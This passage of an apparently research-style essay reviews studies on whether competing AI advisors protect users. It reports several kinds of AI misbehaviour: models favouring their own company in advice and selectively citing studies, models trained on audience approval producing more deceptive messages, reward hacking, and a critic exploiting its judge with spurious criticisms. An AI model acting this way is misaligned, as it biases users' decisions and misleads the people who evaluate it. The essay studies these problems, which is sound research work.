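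For political ideology, the multiplier for the worst-served group was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. With a multiplier of 7, ε has to be below about 0.007 to keep the possible loss under 0.1. With two or three models, the multiplier fell by orders of magnitude because different models gave weight to different groups. For religion, this took four or five models. Dividing people into more groups reduced the fitting error but raised the multiplier by more, so serving everyone with one public rule became harder.

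### From a good fit to a small ε

All these experiments report an average error, whereas ε in the theorems is the largest error for any action and state. An average can be small even if the error in a rare case is large. If the root-mean-square error (the square root of the average squared error) over 1,000 scenarios is 0.03, the error on one of them could still be about 0.95. Collina and colleagues acknowledge that a small average error is necessary but not sufficient, but they consider it a reasonable proxy here because the surveys have few questions and answers.

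The largest error may overstate the problem, because the proof compares expected utilities, which depend only on outcomes that can arise. But an average over all survey answers is also the wrong measure, because errors count for more on the actions that advisors steer the user towards. If every advisor overvalues one expensive drug out of a hundred, the average error is tiny, but the doctor may end up prescribing that drug.

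The ETHICS and MovieLens tests also don't compare different actions in the same situation. Each scenario describes one act, and a high score means the act is morally right. An advisor affects a user by changing which of several options she takes, so the theorem depends on how the advisors' utilities rank those options. The survey data come closer because each question has several answers.

A more basic limitation is that a deployed model may not act on the ratings it gives. A travel assistant might correctly rate the cheaper flight as better value but still recommend the sponsored one because its operator has told it to. It would look well aligned if judged by a fit to its ratings. The models in these experiments had no stake in anyone's decisions, and the first two experiments used a single model from one company. Real competitors might be more varied than a hundred prompts to gpt-4.1-mini,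 which would help the user, or they might share a commercial interest that none of the prompts represented. Collina and colleagues describe their experiments as stylized and leave realistic tests to future work.

### Mistakes that models share

If developers' failures were independent, their models would rarely make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one third expected from random choices. In another dataset, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with about 13% expected from random choices.

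In the first dataset, two models from the same company agreed on their errors only about 2 percentage points more often than models from different companies, after Kim and colleagues accounted for accuracy. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. So as models improve, their remaining mistakes may become more alike.

More recent tests show the same pattern. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. A smaller exploratory check in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six of them wrong, and the wrong answers that GPT-4.1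 and Claude shared tended to be confident.

Mistakes on exams are only indirect evidence about the hull condition, which concerns advisors' preferences. If no advisor can answer a legal question, a perfectly aligned advisor with the same knowledge couldn't answer it either. The user does worse, but so would a user with the aligned advisor, and ε doesn't change. Shared mistakes matter mainly because they undermine the assumption of independence. The training data and methods that lead different companies' models to the same wrong answers could also give them the same misaligned preferences.

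On 98.4% of questions in the Colombian test, at least one model was right. A vote loses most of this advantage, but competition doesn't have to work like a vote. If only one model is right, but it has an interest in the user getting the right answer and can show her the relevant statute, she may believe it even though the other 14 disagree.

Kim and colleagues' third dataset is closer to a test of preferences. Twenty models rated how well applicants' résumés fitted job descriptions, and the researchers labelled some of the pairs by hand. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, departures from the human ratings had a correlation of about 0.65. Kim and colleagues caution that such ratings are subjective, but this makes them more relevant to the hull condition, because a user's preferences are subjective too. If the person who labelled the résumés were the user, the models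 would mostly depart from her judgement in the same direction.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) measured correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Correlations this high sharply limit the benefit of averaging. If *k* advisors have errors of equal size, with correlation ρ between any two, the squared error of their average is ρ + (1 − ρ)/k times that of a single advisor. At the mean correlation of 0.77, averaging the three models would reduce squared error by 15%, and averaging an unlimited number of similar models by only 23%. Correlations among human forecasters are typically between 0.1 and 0.3, according to an earlier source that the paper cites. At 0.2, averaging three people would reduce squared error by 53%.

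Comparing forecasting errors overstates how much models have in common, though, because every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction when something unlikely happens. Even two forecasters who made no mistakes, because both knew the true probability of every event, would have perfectly correlated errors.

Some evidence that models are similar is weaker than it looks. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 100 open-ended requests to 25 models and used a program to score how close the answers were in meaning. Different models' answers to the same request had an average similarity of 71 to 82%. But in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that answers to the same request typically score 70 to 72% even when they express different ideas. Some excess similarity remained after they allowed for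 this, but without human answers for comparison they couldn't say whether the models were unusually alike. They also found that changing the prompt reliably made the answers more varied. Similar writing also doesn't establish similar preferences, since two models can write similar metaphors and still favour different drugs.

### Biases towards a maker

A bias towards an advisor's own company or sponsor is more promising for the user, because a rival may have the opposite bias. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked for such biases by changing a detail in a prompt that shouldn't affect the answer and checking whether it did. This method measures the advice itself, so it is more relevant to the hull condition than a stated rating is.

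In one test, two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, each had to pick the best of four answers. One model had written all four, but they were labelled at random as the work of two Anthropic models and two OpenAI models. An unbiased agent would have picked each label 25% of the time. On a set of mathematical questions, Claude Code picked the answer labelled Claude Opus 3 in 37% of cases and the one labelled GPT-4o in 26%, whereas Codex picked the two equally often. On a set of everyday requests, each agent favoured its own company's label over the other's.

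Both agents also favoured the labels of more capable models over those of weaker ones. A user who consulted both could therefore offset one agent's bias against the other's when choosing between Claude Opus 3 and GPT-4o, but not when choosing between a strong model and a weak one. More simply, she could tell the agents to load only the questions and answers, which eliminated both kinds of bias when Betley and colleagues tried it.

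Three other tests resembled ordinary requests for advice. In the first, a user considering an investment in an AI company asked how likely the "AI bubble" was to burst within five years. In the second, the user quoted a sceptical tweet that tagged one company, and asked how likely it was that any company would reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) with language models. In the third, a user with an interesting job had a better-paid but duller offer from another company, and asked for research on how much an interesting job matters.

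| What Betley and colleagues varied | Claude models | GPT models | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company the user might invest in | Favoured Anthropic | No clear bias | Slightly against Google |
| The company tagged in the tweet | Opus 4.7 and 4.8 favoured Anthropic | No clear bias | Against Google |
| The user's current and prospective employers | Favoured Anthropic | No clear bias | Slightly against Google |

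These biases don't cancel as neatly as those in the drug example. A plain average of the three developers' models would lean towards Anthropic and slightly away from Google. But the hull condition could still hold for these questions, because all the weight could go on the GPT models, which were roughly neutral. The user would then be relying on one unbiased advisor and wouldn't need opposing biases.

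The job test also shows how an advisor can be biased without saying anything false. Claude Fable 5 cited a well-known study of "job crafting", which found that employees can reshape dull work into something more meaningful. It cited the study in 50% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic and in 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It also described the study as more favourable to leaving in the first case. A rival could correct this by citing the studies that Claude left out. A user who didn't suspect a bias would have less reason to look for them, and most models mentioned a possible bias in fewer than 1% of answers. Claude Fable 5 was the exception, mentioning a conflict of interest in about 55% of answers when the offer came from Anthropic, but in only 6% when Anthropic was the current employer.

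In a discussion of *Value Leakage* on the Alignment Forum, one reader objected that AI companies carry different risks, so a model might reasonably give different answers about them. The reader also doubted that different answers show that a model has values. The first objection has some force for the investment question, and Betley and colleagues found that models sometimes treated that question as one about the particular company. It has less force for the tweet, because the user asked about AGI being reached by *any* company. The second objection matters less for the hull condition, because if a model's advice consistently favours Anthropic, a user needs another advisor to offset it, whether or not the model has values.

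Betley and colleagues warn against using their results to rank developers. They designed most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, so the tests were more likely to detect Claude's biases than those of other models. GPT models may have biases that these tests missed.

### Biases on the same side

Betley and colleagues also found a bias in the same direction in every developer's models. They asked models for accurate estimates of obscure quantities, such as the total number of spots on all living giraffes. The user mentioned a bet with a friend that would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. The threshold was the model's median estimate when no bet was mentioned, so an unbiased model's estimates would have fallen on the good side about half the time.

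Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so about 90% of the time, and GPT-5.6 about 58%. Models from the Chinese developers of Qwen and Kimi leaned the same way. No available model favours the bad cause, and it would be strange if one did, so a weighted average can do no better than rely on the least biased model. A user who needs an accurate number therefore gets a worse one, and consulting more companies doesn't solve the problem. However, the bet is artificial, and most of the models recognized it as an attempt to manipulate them.

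Models could also share a bias toward safe choices. Betley and colleagues asked models to choose at random between two leisure activities for a group of friends. GPT, Gemini and some Claude models more often chose the activity they had scored higher in a separate conversation. For GPT-5.5, the correlation between an activity's score and how often the model chose it was 0.82. The low-scoring activities tended to be risky, expensive or controversial, such as a hunting trip. If most developers' models share this bias, a user who would enjoy hunting may not find an advisor that considers it fairly.

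Flattery would have the same effect if every model had some interest in the user doing what she already wanted, because that interest would work like a bonus for any prescription. In one version of the giraffe test, the estimate determined whether the user or her friend would choose the charity, and Claude models leaned towards the user, which hints at such a bias. This result covers only one developer's models, so it doesn't show that all developers' models share the bias.

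AI companies' interest in getting people to use their assistants more is partly shared and partly opposed. Each company wants the user to spend time with its own assistant, and these interests cancel if she must choose one of them. If she can also choose none, some error remains, as it did for the doctor who could prescribe nothing. With three assistants and a bonus of 0.2 for the use of a company's own assistant, the error is about 0.03. But the companies may also all benefit when people rely on AI in general. No rival then gains by advising her to use no assistant, and a bonus of 0.2 for the use of any assistant leaves an error of 0.1.

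Sponsorship can also give assistants opposing interests, as when three travel assistants are sponsored by different airlines, or a shared one, as when the operators of three assistants all earn money from payday loans. The same model could therefore belong to one group that meets the hull condition for flights and another that fails it for loans.

None of these studies measures ε for a group of deployed advisors. Estimating it would require measuring how much of the user's welfare each advisor gives up for its own interest. A tester could, for example, adapt the flight test by starting with equal fares and raising the sponsored one until the assistant stops recommending it. If that happens when the sponsored flight costs $400 more, the sponsor's sale counts for as much in the assistant's recommendations as $400 of the traveller's money.

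Suppose the tester finds values of $300, $400 and $600 for three assistants with different sponsors. Weighting the assistants by 4/9, 3/9 and 2/9 then adds $133 to the value of each sponsor's flight. If the traveller has to fly with one of the three airlines, the offset removes this amount and ε is 0. If she can also choose a fourth airline or stay at home, ε is about $67, and she could be up to $133 worse off on average than with an aligned advisor.

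## Simulations and experiments with competing advisors

A small ε protects the user only if the advisors compete and the user responds to them roughly as the theory assumes. Collina and colleagues checked their result for the selection game by solving small games on a computer. Other researchers have trained language models to win over an audience, had models argue in front of a judge, or measured how well people resist a persuasive AI system.

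### Solving the selection game by computer

Collina and colleagues simulated the simplest version of the selection game, in which the user has no evidence of her own and the advisor she picks sends her one message recommending an action. An advisor's rule therefore lists one recommendation for each state. The user picks the advisor whose recommendations would serve her best on average and follows the one it sends.

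The payoffs come from three tables. Two are invented, with three states, three or four actions and five advisors. The third uses the MovieLens film ratings. Its states are six genres, and in each genre an advisor can recommend one of the three films with the most ratings. Each of the six advisors represents fans of one genre. An advisor's utility for a film is the average rating from its group of fans, and the user's utility is the average rating from everyone.

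The simulation looks for an equilibrium by letting the advisors outbid each other.

1. Each advisor starts with the rule it would choose if it had no rivals, and the user picks the advisor whose rule is best for her.
2. An advisor that she passed over looks for a rule that she would prefer to the current winner's and that would also raise its own payoff. If it finds one, she switches to that advisor.
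3. This continues until no advisor can find such a rule.

One of the invented tables is small enough to work through by hand. In each state, a different one of the actions A, B and C is right and gives the user 0.92. The other two give her 0.10, and a safe action, H, always gives her 0.78. Every advisor gets 0.70 from the safe action. Advisor 1 gets 0.95 from the right action in state 1, but only 0.10 from the right action in states 2 and 3. Advisor 2 favours the right action only in state 2, and Advisor 3 only in state 3. If the states are equally likely and only these three advisors compete, the bidding can go like this:

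| | Recommendations in states 1, 2 and 3 | User | Advisor 1 | Advisor 2 | Advisor 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user starts with Advisor 1 | A, H, H | 0.83 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Advisor 2 outbids Advisor 1 | A, B, H | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| Advisor 3 outbids Advisor 2 | A, B, C | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.38 |

Each bid benefits the advisor that makes it, but all three advisors end up with less than they had at the start, and the user gets her best possible outcome.

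Without Advisor 3, the bidding would stop at the second row. But Advisor 2 could also have outbid Advisor 1 by recommending H, B and C, which suits it equally well. Advisor 1 would then have responded by recommending the right action in every state. How well the user does can therefore depend on which bid an advisor makes when several suit it equally well.

For this reason, Collina and colleagues also calculated the worst equilibrium for the user. If the advisors she did not choose copy the winner's rule, her payoff stays the same and the result is still an equilibrium, so only the cases in which all the advisors use the same rule need to be checked. In the example above, that means checking 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 cases instead of about a billion combinations of rules for five advisors.

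They repeated this for sets of one advisor up to the full five or six. Even in the worst equilibrium, the user's utility never fell below the guaranteed minimum, which is her first-best minus 2ε. It sometimes equalled this minimum when ε was above zero, so the guarantee can't be improved in general, but it was usually higher. In most cases, adding just a second advisor improved her utility significantly. With the film ratings, the bidding left her with more utility than the worst equilibrium for about a quarter of the sets.

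The differences in the film results are very small, though. If the six genres are equally likely, the user's first-best is 0.85. The romance fans would serve her worst as her only advisor, and even they would get her about 0.842. Competition could therefore add at most about 0.04 stars on a five-star scale.

Collina and colleagues also report that a lower ε strongly predicts a higher payoff for the user. They calculated ε only over the outcomes that can arise in equilibrium or under the aligned rule, as the weaker version of the hull condition allows. In the example with three advisors, the full condition fails because no weighted mix of their utilities ranks the right action above the safe one in every state. But the only equilibrium gives the user her first-best, and an equal mix fits her utility perfectly over the outcomes included in the calculation, so ε is 0. Calculating this ε requires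 solving the game first, so the correlation doesn't show that anyone could predict the user's payoff from the advisors' interests alone.

The simulated user is also simpler than the one in the theory. In the second row of the table, the advisor recommends the safe action only in state 3. A user who reasoned by Bayes' rule would infer from this recommendation that the state is 3 and take action C instead, but the simulated user follows the recommendation. The guarantee applies to her too, because the aligned rule recommends the right action in every state.

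The simulation represents each advisor as a column of numbers and uses a program to search for its best bid, with no language models involved. The results confirm the mathematics and show that the user often does better than the guaranteed minimum, but the simulation doesn't test whether AI companies or their models would outbid each other in this way.

### Training models to win an audience

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to compete for an audience's approval with sales pitches, election statements and social media posts. Each model wrote more than one message for each product, candidate or news story. GPT-4o mini then played 20 people with different personalities, who commented on the messages and chose between them. El and Zou trained the model on the message that most of these people preferred. In one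 version, called text feedback, the model also learned to predict their comments.

El and Zou then tested the trained models on new products, candidates and stories. They had GPT-4o compare each message with its source and flag false or misleading claims. These are the results for text feedback:

| Task | Model | How often the audience preferred the trained model to the original | Misleading messages before training | Misleading messages after training |
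|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |

El and Zou give more dramatic-sounding figures in their abstract, as listed for ICML 2026: a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing, a 4.9% gain in vote share with 22.3% more disinformation, and a 7.5% boost in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation. The gains are percentage points above an even split with the untrained model. The increases in deception are relative to low starting rates, so the 188.6% is a rise from 1.7% to 4.8% of posts. The two sales figures come from different training methods, and the two election figures come from different models.

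El and Zou also checked for populist rhetoric in the election statements and for encouragement of unsafe behaviour in the posts. Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and type of harm, even though the models were instructed to be truthful. The exception was Llama's disinformation on social media. When real people compared Llama's sales pitches, they preferred the trained model's in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%).

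Deception probably accounts for little of the models' success. After training, Llama's sales pitches beat the original model's 5.9 percentage points more often than an even split, but the share of misleading pitches rose by only 0.3 points. Even if every additional misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, they would explain only about 0.3 of the 5.9 points. But GPT-4o may have missed subtler exaggerations.

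The experiment doesn't contradict Collina and colleagues' theorem, because two of the theorem's assumptions don't hold. The first is the hull condition. The messages that the audience compares all promote the same product or candidate, and the only goal is to be chosen. No mix of these interests reflects whether the product is good, and nobody gains by exposing a false claim. In one example, a trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The maker of a rival case would have had a reason to point this out, but none took part.

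The other assumption is that the user knows how good each advisor's rule is for her. In the selection game, she compares advisors by how well their advice turns out, so she would not choose one that invented product features. El and Zou's audience saw only the messages and could not check them. Advisors who want to be chosen then benefit from saying whatever looks best, as they do in a selection game with unreliable evaluations.

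### Debate before a weaker judge

Debate experiments come closer to the theory in one respect, because one of the two advisors always gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Researchers usually assign two models opposite answers to a question, and a person or a weaker model judges the debate. The researchers compare the judge's accuracy with its accuracy under no advice or under "consultancy", in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time.

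Consultancy is a much weaker benchmark than a single aligned advisor. If the judge had one advisor and knew that it shared her goal, she could accept its answer. A consultant is as likely to argue for the wrong answer as for the right one, so she learns nothing from which side it argues.

The hull condition fails in these debates, as it does for lawyers who care only about winning, so the experiments can't test what Collina and colleagues' theorem predicts about advisors with partly shared interests. But they can test whether a real judge benefits from hearing both sides, as the theorem assumes.

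Early results on debate depended on who could see the evidence. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that short debates about a reading passage didn't help judges in experiments by Parrish and colleagues in 2022. In 2023, Michael and colleagues found that debate worked better than consultancy when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) attributes many of the human judges' errors under consultancy in that study to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence.

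In 2024, Khan and colleagues found that debates between stronger models also helped weaker models that couldn't see the text to judge correctly. Making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, the opposite of what happened in El and Zou's experiment. The likely reason is that each debater faced an opponent that could see the same text and had an incentive to argue for the other answer. Kenton and colleagues found that when the judge could see all the evidence, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

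Carro and colleagues then ran their own experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. The questions covered ten scientific and technological topics that few people know well, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic. Each judge chose one of two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. In the consultancy version, judges questioned a single copy instead.

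| Judge | Correct before debate | Correct after debate | Correct before consultancy | Correct after consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% | 84.4% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% | Not tested | Not tested |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | Not tested | Not tested |

People's improvement after debate was statistically significant, but the comparison with consultancy is less clear. The debate group's initial accuracy was about ten percentage points lower. Judging from the percentages, that group had about 90 people and the consultancy group about 80, so the nine-point difference in their final accuracy could easily be due to chance. Even after the debate, people did only slightly better than a coin toss.

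Participants' confidence gave some indication of whether they were right. In a larger sample that included people who went on to discuss the debate in groups, those who reported confidence of at least 75 out of 100 were right 74% of the time. The accuracy of several people's combined answers, weighted by confidence, rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This suggests that users who disagree about what rival advisors have told them might get better answers by voting.

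The researchers didn't give the language models in the table any initial belief. When they told Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy fell from 13% before the debate to 8% after it. Hearing both sides evidently doesn't guarantee that a judge will correct a mistake, even when one side is telling the truth. A judge that updated by Bayes' rule couldn't become less accurate on average by reading more arguments.

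### When does a critic help?

Most debate experiments force one model to defend a false answer. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, removed this requirement. One model solved a programming or logic problem, and a second copy of it, the critic, decided whether to agree with the solution. A weaker model then judged whether the solution was correct. In the baseline, the judge heard only the first model argue for its own answer.

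Elasky and colleagues tested five pairs of models. Their measure, macro-F1, gives equal importance to recognizing correct and incorrect solutions.

| Task | Model that solves and criticizes | Judge | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | +15.7 points |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 points |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points |
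| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 points (not significant) |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 points (not significant) |

In the three successful pairs, the share of wrong solutions the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. The critic was better than the judge at spotting errors, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two pairs, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had the critic's opinion. Because they tested only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat it as a hypothesis that these differences explain the results. They also found that letting the models reply to each other made no difference, so one independent critique was enough.

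This shows one way adding an advisor might fail to help a real user. In the main theorem, the user can ignore an advisor that adds nothing, but a real user who already has a second opinion may check less carefully and miss something she would have found herself. The results also may not carry over to advice about jobs or holidays, because programs and logic puzzles have answers that a judge can test.

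The models in all these experiments followed prompts and didn't learn from winning or losing. The experiments are therefore a poor test of strategic behaviour, because assigned goals can affect how well a model argues. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models are more persuasive when they argue for what they believe.

Some researchers have trained models through debate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), a model learned from another model's ratings of its answers. Adding a critic reduced reward hacking, in which a model earns high ratings without doing the task well. The paper contrasts this with another 2026 experiment, on mathematical problems, in which the answers became more accurate but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious criticisms. A rival that learns can therefore get better at exposing errors or at misleading the judge.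 The theorem excludes the second possibility because it assumes the user can't be fooled.

### Can people discount an interested advisor?

Unlike the user in the theory, real people seem to find it hard to ignore claims that an advisor would make whether or not they were true. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI system or a person who argued for it, and rated it again. The researchers didn't tell participants which they were talking to.

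The AI systems shifted opinions by about 14 points compared with a conversation about something else. Elite competitive debaters shifted them by about 8 points and professional canvassers by about 7, despite large cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, an AI system raised the average charitable donation by 21 pence out of a possible £1, and canvassers raised it by 7 pence. Five to ten months later, the AI systems' effect on opinions had fallen to about 2 points, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

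People who change their minds may have learned something relevant, so a change of mind isn't a mistake in itself. It is more worrying that accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with persuasion. The share of inaccurate claims in a conversation was also almost uncorrelated (0.05) with how strongly participants felt that the other party had lied or made things up.

Volume appears to explain much of the AI systems' advantage. They averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI systems to messages of human length, written at human speed, the number of claims fell to about 12, and the systems did no better than debaters who had practised against them.

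This matters for competition between advisors because the main theorem assumes that an advisor can't drown out its rivals. If one assistant makes 37 claims and several are wrong, a rival needs time to refute them, and the user has to read and understand the refutations. A length limit might help. Carro and colleagues allowed each debater only 100 words per turn, which may be one reason people coped with two advisors at once. Hackenburg and colleagues' participants heard from only one side, so those experiments can't show what happens when an equally fluent rival argues the opposite.

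The first three experiments in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) suggest that, over a long conversation, people adjust to an AI assistant's reliability when they receive feedback on the correct answers, but not otherwise. A traveller who later sees a cheaper fare gets this feedback, but a patient who recovers slowly may never learn that another drug would have worked faster. The assumption that the user knows each advisor's rule is therefore more plausible for flights than for medicine.

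The results with "Sponsored" labels in the book-shopping experiment by Salvi and colleagues suggest that telling people about an advisor's interests may not be enough. However, sponsorship was random, so the sponsored books were no worse than the others on average, and someone who noticed the label and took the recommendation anyway may not have lost much. The experiment shows that an assistant can steer people, but it doesn't measure how much worse off they are than they would be with an aligned advisor.

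### The missing experiment

None of these studies combines strategic models with known, opposed payoffs and real users who act on their advice. Carro and colleagues' experiment comes closest, since its human judges heard from two rival debaters, but the debaters had no stake in what the judges did and could not adapt to each other.

A direct test might use the flight example. Participants would book a flight with one of three airlines and keep whatever they saved. Every assistant would know all the fares, and its payoff would be the participant's saving plus a fixed bonus if she booked with its sponsor. If each assistant had a different sponsor and the bonuses were equal, the hull condition would hold exactly.

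| Assistants | What the theory predicts for the participant |
|---|---|
| One, with no sponsor | She gets the best flight |
| One, with a sponsor | She may do worse |
| Three, each with a different sponsor | She gets the best flight in every equilibrium |
| Three, all with the same sponsor | She may do no better than with one |

The assistants would have to see how their rivals' rules performed and revise their own between rounds. Otherwise, the experiment would test only advisors who ignore each other, for whom the guarantee doesn't hold. The researchers would also need to check that each model pursued the payoff in its instructions, and train it to do so if a prompt wasn't enough. They could also vary whether participants saw each assistant's past results before choosing.

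If participants with three rival assistants still booked poor flights, the researchers could give the same conversations to a program that knew the assistants' rules and applied Bayes' rule. If the program chose well, the assistants had disclosed enough information and the participants had failed to use it. If the program also chose badly, the assistants hadn't reached the kind of equilibrium the theorem describes. About 200 people per condition would usually be enough to detect a drop in the share of best bookings from 90% with the unsponsored assistant to 80% with the three rivals.
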